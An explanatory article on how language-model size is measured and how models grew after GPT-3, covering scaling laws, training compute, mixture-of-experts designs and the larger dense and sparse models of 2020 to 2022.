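# The growth of language models since GPT-3, including the larger Chinese-language models

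## What the size of a language model means

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. In 2020 the American company OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this was ten times as many as in any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. Companies and institutes in the United States, China, South Korea, Russia and elsewhere have since built larger models, and by 2026 some Chinese ones had more than a trillion parameters.

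The parameter count is the usual measure of a language model's size, but it doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on. Many recent models also use only a small part of their parameters at a time. "Bigger" may therefore refer to the total parameters a model stores, the active parameters it uses for each token, or the amount of arithmetic used to train it, and how models rank can depend on which measure is used.

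### Parameters and tokens

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called parameters. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines parameters as the learnable variables, or weights, that the training process adjusts. A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion of these numbers. They work together, and a single parameter does not usually correspond to a particular fact or word.

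Nearly all the models in this history are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, attention holds about 38% of the parameters in a typical mid-sized model, and the feed-forward parts hold about 50%. Most of the rest are in the embedding table, which turns each piece of text into a row of numbers for the layers to process.

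GPT-3's parameter count can be checked by hand. The model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent each piece of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of parameters in the layers of a standard transformer as 12 × layers × width², which is 173.9 billion for GPT-3. The embedding tables add about 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion. Of the 12 in the formula, 4 come from attention and 8 from the feed-forward part, so the feed-forward part holds about two thirds of GPT-3's parameters.

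A tokenizer, a program separate from the model, splits text into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their tokenizer turned 16.2 billion words of mostly English web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the tokenizer and the language, so token counts do not convert into words at a fixed rate.

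### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with random parameters. The model receives a sequence of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A formula scores how well those probabilities matched the real text, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to change each parameter so that the real text would have been a little more probable. The cycle then repeats on new text.

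For GPT-3, each training cycle covered up to 3.2 million tokens and all of pretraining covered 300 billion, counting repeats, so the parameters changed roughly 100,000 times. Brown and colleagues drew more heavily on sources they considered better, so training went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but through less than half of the much larger collection of filtered web pages.

The score is called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model assigns the invented probabilities below. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

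| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The penalties add up to 6.91. Their average over the three tokens, 2.30, is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If further training raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.16 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.61.

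Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so it is the same measurement on another scale. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10. Loosely, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The improved version has a perplexity of 5. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as an untrained one roughly does, would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

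Greene shows that the loss, when calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats prediction and compression as equivalent and argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models.

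Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants in their loss formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenizer, so two models' losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and adjusted for any difference in tokens. Raschka adds that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, although he finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance well. Part of the gap between loss and task success comes from later training, which he says lets a model use the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

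### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or 4 more. Each parameter therefore costs about 6 operations per training token:

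training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Researchers often shorten this to C = 6ND. GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, so its training compute was about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

Brown and colleagues calculate that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, using the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that performed a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this.

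The formula leaves out the computation that attention layers use to compare tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues put this at less than 10% of the total for the models they examined, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives between 1% and 2% for GPT-3. This share grows with the length of the passages a model trains on, so the estimate is too low for training on very long documents.

Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can use more of one and less of the other, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. Brown and colleagues list two models that took nearly the same compute. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model from Facebook, had 355 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens and took 4.3 × 10^21 operations. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had about 2.7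 billion parameters, more than seven times as many, but trained on 300 billion tokens and took 4.8 × 10^21 operations.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes the usual design, in which several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single one in each layer, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. The attention parts are unchanged, and every token passes through them.

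In a layer with four experts that runs two per token, the router's parameters are multiplied by the token's internal numbers to give one score per expert, say 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The router keeps the two highest scores, which belong to experts 1 and 3, and converts them into weights that add up to 1, here 0.73 and 0.27. Only experts 1 and 3 process the token, and the layer's output is 0.73 times the result from expert 1 plus 0.27 times the result from expert 3. The next token may go to a different pair, and the same token may go to different experts in the next layer. Training sets the router's parameters along with all the others, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts in advance.

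Mixture-of-experts models separate the total number of parameters from the number used per token, which are equal in a dense model. The formulas in *MoRE* (2026) show that total parameters grow with the number of experts in each layer, while the arithmetic per token grows with the number of experts that run, so a developer can add experts without adding much arithmetic. The routers add few parameters. In a model of 1.01 billion parameters in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), they accounted for 83,000. *MoRE* traces the standard router to papers from 2017 and 2022, and the first experiments with a trillion parameters relied on this design.

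Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. The difference of 34 billion must be in the six experts per layer that a token doesn't use. That makes each expert about 5.7 billion parameters, summed over all the layers, and leaves a little under 2 billion that every token uses. The guide assigns about 5 billion to this shared part, which fits the total but would make the active count 15.5 billion instead of 13 billion. The name is misleading on either estimate, because eight times 7 billion is 56 billion, which is more than the model's total. Later models have more experts, and each is much smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 per layer and uses 8 for each token. *When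 Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists it at 30.5 billion total parameters and 3.3 billion active.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces arithmetic but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all of them have to be available. *MoE-Spec* (2026) points out that a model working on many tokens together has to load every expert that any of those tokens selects, which can be nearly all of them. If each token chose 8 of a layer's 128 experts at random, 32 tokens would together use about 87% of them on average.

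*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* cautions that active parameters are also an imperfect guide to compute. Its mixture-of-experts model has 1.01 billion parameters in total and 302 million active ones, but about 197 million of the active ones belong to the two tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. Looking up a row in the first table takes almost no arithmetic, yet the whole table counts as active. In a model the size of GPT-3, such tables make up well under 1% of the parameters, so the distortion is negligible.

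### Comparing two models

Three invented models show how measures of size can differ. Model A is dense and has 10 billion parameters. Model B is a mixture of experts that uses 4 billion shared parameters for every token, plus 4 of its 64 experts, which have 1.5 billion parameters each. It has 4 + 64 × 1.5 = 100 billion parameters in total, of which 4 + 4 × 1.5 = 10 billion are active for each token. Model C is built exactly like Model A but is trained on ten times as much text.

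| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Model B | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Model C | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |

Model B has ten times the parameters of Model A but takes the same amount of arithmetic to train. In practice it would cost somewhat more, because its parameters take up ten times the memory and have to be spread over more chips. Model C is no larger than Model A by either parameter count, but took ten times the compute to train.

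Real models differ in the same way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 next to Chinchilla, a dense model that the Google subsidiary DeepMind described in 2022. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, well under half of GPT-3's, but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Its training took 5.63 × 10^23 operations, about 1.8 times as many as GPT-3's. Which model is bigger depends on what is being counted, so the comparisons that follow name the quantity each time.

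Anyone can count a model's parameters if its files are published, but training compute cannot be counted from the files, and many developers do not report it. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on a database of more than 3,700 models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Where a developer gives no figure for compute, Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Failing that, it estimates compute from the number of chips and the training time, which requires guessing how busy the chips were, or from the model's test scores. Its 90% confidence range extends a factor of 3 either way for estimates it calls confident, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones, so two speculative estimates that differ by a factor of five do not establish which model took more compute to train.

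## GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, 2020

The largest dense language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, with Microsoft's Turing-NLG, and each increase improved results. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published formulas predicting the gains from further increases, and in May the company described GPT-3, which was ten times the size of Turing-NLG. Some readers concluded that size alone would keep producing new abilities, while others thought the approach was close to its limits.

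### The Kaplan scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each on text held back from training. The parameter counts exclude the embedding tables, because the results followed a cleaner pattern without them. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the amount varied from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so a run on the full collection went through it between five and six times.

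The shape of a model made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Scale mattered much more. The loss followed a power law in each of N, D and C as long as the other two did not limit performance, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

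| Limiting quantity | Predicted loss | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Under a power law, every doubling of compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, whether the model is small or large. This makes progress predictable, but with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

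The compute formula assumes that the developer divides the compute between parameters and training in the best way. To find that division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, in which S is the number of training steps:

loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that remains however long the model trains, and it shrinks slowly as the model grows. The second is the loss added by stopping early, and it shrinks quickly as training continues. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 100,000 steps, the first term is about 2.28 and the second about 0.05. Doubling either the parameters or the steps would double the compute, but doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.12 and doubling the steps by only 0.02. After 10,000 steps, either choice would lower the loss by about the same amount.

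Under this formula, the most efficient use of compute is to train a very large model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained for longer. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model stopped at 10% above that level needs 2.7 times as many parameters as one stopped at 2%, but reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

### What to do with a hundred times the compute

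The best model size, according to Kaplan and colleagues, grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.27. For a hundredfold increase in compute, that gives

parameters: 100^0.73 ≈ 29 times as many

training tokens: 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5 times as many

The two increases multiply to give the factor of 100. The predicted loss falls by about 21%. Training would need only about 15% more steps, because each step would cover roughly three times as much text.

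The constants fitted in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" imply that one petaflop/s-day of compute is best spent training a model of about 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. For a hundred petaflop/s-days, the figures are about 37 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls from 15 to fewer than 2. A DeepMind team revised this result in 2022, finding that training text should grow about as fast as the number of parameters.

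Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws could not hold indefinitely. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than was possible under the data law. The two predictions cross at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, although each figure could be off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. They had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to say where the laws would fail. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of the compute at the predicted crossing.

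### GPT-3's experiments

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. They cited the scaling laws as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical, and trained GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. Even so, GPT-3 was smaller than was advised at the time. For its compute, the Kaplan formula gives a best size of roughly 500 billion parameters, or somewhat less after correcting for the amount of text in each training step.

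Brown and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models would be better at picking up a task from their input. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues did not change the models' parameters. In their few-shot tests, they gave the model a number of solved examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one to complete. For addition, the input contained 50 sums with their answers and then a new sum. The models could process only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited the number of examples. They also ran one-shot tests, with a single example, and zero-shot tests, with only an instruction.

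The next table gives few-shot accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. In ANLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. The last task is to restore a word spelled backwards.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 | Reversed words |
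|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 32.5 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 30.9 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 32.5 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 33.5 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 33.1 | 0.30 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 36.8 | 0.44 |

TriviaQA scores rose with each increase in model size, and GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0 and could search 21 million documents. Accuracy on addition barely improved up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rose sharply. Memorization probably doesn't explain the arithmetic results, because GPT-3 answered 80% of three-digit additions correctly, yet when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems, they found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes also point away from memorization, since they included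 failing to carry a 1.

The seven smaller models did no better than guessing on ANLI. GPT-3 was only slightly better in the first round, but in the third it closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best result of the time. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%, and rephrasing the question did not help. Accuracy at reversing the letters in words stayed near zero at every model size. The models receive text as tokens instead of individual letters, so they have to infer how words are spelled to do this task.

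Brown and colleagues also asked about 80 Americans per model to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model's articles and 52% of the time for GPT-3's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The loss was more regular than these scores. It continued to follow a power law, with at most a slight bend, over about a hundred times more compute than Kaplan and colleagues had covered. Loss could therefore fall smoothly while performance rose suddenly on one task and did not improve on another. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested in January that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes in what a model can do.

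Each of the eight models in these experiments trained on 300 billion tokens, so GPT-3, the largest, had 1,400 times the parameters of the smallest and about 1,400 times the training compute. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of parameters from that of compute.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern argued that GPT-3 supported the strong form of the hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, such as the transformer, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to reduce the loss. Gwern had expected the gains to be shrinking by 100 billion parameters, but the loss kept falling as predicted, and GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples in its input although nobody had designed it to do so.

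Gwern's essay explains why learning to predict text might lead a model to understand it. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, improvements in understanding hardly lower the average number of bits per character. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always chooses "she" over "he" saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that picks at random. People predicting the same kind of text reach about 0.7 bits. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people must consist of things like causality, common sense and other people's intentions, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to have learned these things.

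This argument assumes a model that reaches human-level prediction, and doesn't show that a real one will. Gwern acknowledged this, and had long found the argument unconvincing for that reason. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it showed progress at a size that someone could afford to build. However, Gwern overstated that progress in one part of the essay, writing that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first number is in bits, but the second uses natural logarithms. On the same scale, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by a quarter.

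*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### Objections in 2020

Gwern, an advocate of scaling, recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that researchers' usual first reaction was to call the GPT-3 paper disappointing, because a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on standard tests.

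Some critics thought that increasing scale was already bringing diminishing returns. Brown and colleagues quote one group's finding that doubling the size of the best model had raised its score by only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The group concluded that adding more hardware and data was the wrong path. GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86% with them. Part of the test had leaked into GPT-3's training text, but its score on the clean part was within half a point of its overall score. The results answered the critics on LAMBADA, but GPT-3 still scored near chance on some other tasks.

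A second objection was that a text predictor does not understand what it writes about. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and it had no experience of the physical world to draw on. Gwern replied that such mistakes are also prediction errors, so further training should reduce them. Brown and colleagues conceded that their training method gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and they expected pure prediction to reach its limits at some point. They suggested adding images or further training based on human judgments. They also could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples in its input or recognized one it had met in training. Its results on made-up tasks such as unscrambling words suggested that it learned from the examples, but its ability to translate had to come from training.

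Another objection was that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, and that better models might need more than exists. The 2020 scaling laws eased this concern, because a hundredfold increase in compute called for only 3.5 times as much text. GPT-3's training had also used less than half of the 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages available. In hindsight, this was the weakest of the replies, since it relied on the scaling laws' estimate of how much data was needed, which DeepMind revised in 2022.

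Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that a model of this size was expensive and inconvenient to run, but noted that it had to be trained only once for many people to use, and that producing 100 pages of text took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity. They also expected developers to train smaller models to imitate large ones. Gwern compared the cost with that of government projects instead of research grants, and estimated that even a GPT-3 scaled up a hundredfold would cost at most about 1% of what the Manhattan Project did.

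Gwern's essay described an arms race to build larger models as unlikely. Gwern thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware and budgets but did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling, and was unsure about Chinese companies. Within about a year, developers in both the United States and China had announced models larger than GPT-3.

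## English-language models larger than GPT-3, 2021 to 2022

Developers passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in two ways. Google built mixture-of-experts (or sparse) models, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters but used only a small part of them for each token. AI21 Labs, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and later Google built dense models larger than GPT-3, the largest being Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. The largest dense models took more compute to train than the sparse models, despite having fewer parameters.

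### Sparse models

The first sparse model above 175 billion parameters came out in June 2020, a month after GPT-3. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes this Google model, which had 600 billion parameters and translated 100 languages into English. Every second layer had 2,048 experts, and each token went to at most two of them. Training took four days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips (TPUs), or 22 core-years. The best dense model for the same job had only 2.3 billion parameters but took 235.5 core-years. The sparse model also translated better. Its average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 13.5 points above that of separate models for each language, compared with 6.1 points for the dense model. Lepikhin and colleagues also tried a trillion-parameter version but left out its results because of numerical problems in training.

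*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. Earlier researchers had thought a router needed at least two experts per token, because it could learn only by comparing them. The router scores in the earlier four-expert example, 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, correspond to probabilities of 0.61, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.03. In a Switch model, only expert 1 would process the token, and the layer would multiply the result by 0.61. Because the router's probability still affects the output, training can adjust the router.

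The chips need to know in advance how many tokens an expert may receive, so each expert has a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,200 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to 375 tokens. If the router assigns 450 tokens to expert 1, 75 of them skip that layer's experts and pass to the next layer unchanged. A higher capacity factor reduces the number of skipped tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots. In the Switch experiments, typically fewer than 1% of tokens skipped a layer's experts.

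Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest get little training. Fedus and colleagues add a penalty to the loss to prevent this:

penalty = 0.01 × E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E)

E is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that go to an expert, and P is the average probability that the router gives that expert. If four experts each have a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, the penalty is 0.01. If one expert has 70% of both and the others have 10% each, the penalty is about 0.021. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the router's probability for the busy expert.

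The main test compared Switch models with T5, a family of dense Google models from 2019. T5-Base has 223 million parameters. A Switch version with 64 experts had about 3.8 billion parameters but did the same amount of arithmetic per token. On the same 32 TPU cores, it reached T5-Base's loss in one seventh of the time. It was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, a dense model that does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Adding more experts helped, but by less each time.

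Fedus and colleagues then built two much larger models, Switch-XXL and Switch-C. The next table compares them with the largest T5. The losses in the table are for filling in missing text, so they are not comparable with GPT-3's.

| | T5-XXL | Switch-XXL | Switch-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 11 billion | 395 billion | 1,571 billion |
| Operations to process one sequence | 6.3 trillion | 6.3 trillion | 0.89 trillion |
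| Loss after 500,000 steps | 1.095 | 1.008 | 1.043 |

Switch-C had a lower loss than T5-XXL with about a seventh of the arithmetic, so extra parameters were useful even when each token used few of them. Switch-XXL had an even lower loss, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its arithmetic. It also scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C.

A lower loss did not help equally on all tasks. After fine-tuning, Switch-XXL beat T5-XXL on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, by 47.5 to 42.9, but lost on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by 87.5 to 89.3. Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text as T5-XXL before fine-tuning, so the comparison somewhat understates what it could have done.

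*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google model with fewer but much larger experts than Switch-C. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters in total, with 64 experts in every second layer, and used two of them for each token. It had 96.6 billion active parameters per token, compared with 1.5 billion for Switch-C. On 29 of the tasks from the GPT-3 paper, GLaM averaged 62.7 without examples and 68.1 with several, compared with 56.9 and 65.2 for GPT-3.

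GLaM's training text was different from GPT-3's, and probably better. In a separate test with a smaller model, Du and colleagues found that 143 billion tokens of filtered web pages gave better results than about 7 trillion tokens of unfiltered ones. They also trained dense and sparse models on the same text, with similar arithmetic per token. The dense and sparse models performed about equally at small sizes, and the sparse models were better at large ones. This result is stronger evidence for the sparse design than the comparison with GPT-3.

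Training GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours, about a third of the 1,287 for GPT-3. The saving came from newer chips and better software, as GLaM trained on twice as many tokens and used about 10% more compute in total. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM already matched or slightly exceeded GPT-3 with half the compute and a sixth of the energy, and part of that saving came from its sparse design. Like other sparse models, GLaM needed enough chips to hold all its parameters, which is expensive when few people are using it.

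### Dense models

Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters, barely more than GPT-3. According to the forum post *New GPT-3 competitor*, earlier trends had suggested that any successor would have at least ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. In *Jurassic-1*, Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) concentrated on efficiency instead. They used fewer, wider layers than GPT-3 (76 instead of 96) and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, some of which covered whole phrases. English text took 28% fewer tokens than with GPT-3's tokenizer, so 300 billion tokens covered more text.

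Jurassic-1 predicted text better than GPT-3 in 16 of 19 collections of text, including legal documents and computer code, and its average loss per byte was 13% lower. However, both models averaged 66.7% accuracy on ten tasks for which they were given no examples.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020. It published the results a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which also described five smaller models.

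Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) explain why a dense model of this size was hard to train. Training takes about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter and the values used to update it, or 10.6 terabytes in total. The largest chips available to them held 80 gigabytes, so they divided the layers into 35 consecutive groups and split the layers in each group across 8 chips. One copy of the model therefore took up about 38 gigabytes on each of 280 chips. With 3,360 chips, 12 copies could process different text at the same time. At that scale, the chips ran at 36% of their maximum speed, partly because they had to exchange results and wait for one another.

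Google announced PaLM in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. PaLM was a dense model, though *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) attributes its size to a sparse design. The confusion may come from the model's name, which refers to Pathways, Google's system for running a computation across many chips.

### Why 1.6 trillion parameters was not ten times GPT-3

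The next table applies the formula from the first section, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, to each model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard translation model | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9 × 10^21 | 0.03 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 1.5 billion | about 520 billion | 5 × 10^21 | 0.015 |
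| GLaM | 1,200 billion | 96.6 billion | 600 billion | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.6 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 530 billion | about 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.0 |

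Two of the token counts are inferred. The count for Switch-C assumes 500,000 steps of about a million tokens each, the batch size that Fedus and colleagues used for smaller models. The count for Megatron-Turing NLG is calculated from the size of each text source, its share of the training and the number of passes through it. For Gopher, Rae and colleagues report a higher total of 6.3 × 10^23 operations because they include calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.

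Switch-C had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but nearly all of them were in its experts. Fedus and colleagues list dimensions that imply about 25.6 million parameters per expert, so the 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers hold 1.57 trillion in total. A token uses at most one expert in each layer, so only about 0.1% of the model is active at a time. GPT-3 uses more than 100 times as many parameters per token.

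The formula leaves out routing and other overheads, so Switch-C's real compute was higher than the table shows, but it would have to be more than 60 times the table's figure to equal GPT-3's. Switch-C's abilities were also lower than its parameter count would suggest. Switch-XXL, the better of the two large Switch models on most measures, scored 47.5 on TriviaQA after fine-tuning, while GPT-3 scored 68.0 with a single example and no fine-tuning. GLaM had fewer total parameters than Switch-C but used about 70 times as much compute, and it outperformed GPT-3. The total parameter count is equally uninformative about Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse Chinese model from 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters.

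Parameter count predicted compute better among the dense models, but still not reliably. Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM were almost the same size, but PaLM used three times as much compute because it trained on nearly three times as much text.

### What greater size brought

Rae and colleagues trained all six models in the Gopher family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, so differences between the models come from size and the compute that goes with it. On 152 tasks, they compared the largest model, also called Gopher, with whichever smaller model did best on each task, usually the one with 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's score was more than 25% higher on 79 tasks, up to 25% higher on 57, and no better on the other 16.

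The gains were largest in reading and factual knowledge. The next table shows percent accuracy on four-option multiple-choice exams, where guessing gives 25%.

| Subject | 7.1 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, high school | 30.6 | 71.6 |
| US history, high school | 27.9 | 78.9 |
| Medical genetics | 24.0 | 69.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 23.9 | 72.4 |
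| Formal logic | 18.3 | 35.7 |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| Mathematics, high school | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 28.0 | 25.0 |

Gopher could recognize a named fallacy in an argument, which depends largely on vocabulary and general knowledge, but it did much worse on formal logic and no better than guessing on high-school mathematics. Rae and colleagues concluded that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems. Their exam method may have understated the models' ability in these subjects, because the models had to choose an answer without first writing out any working, which is a greater handicap in algebra than in history.

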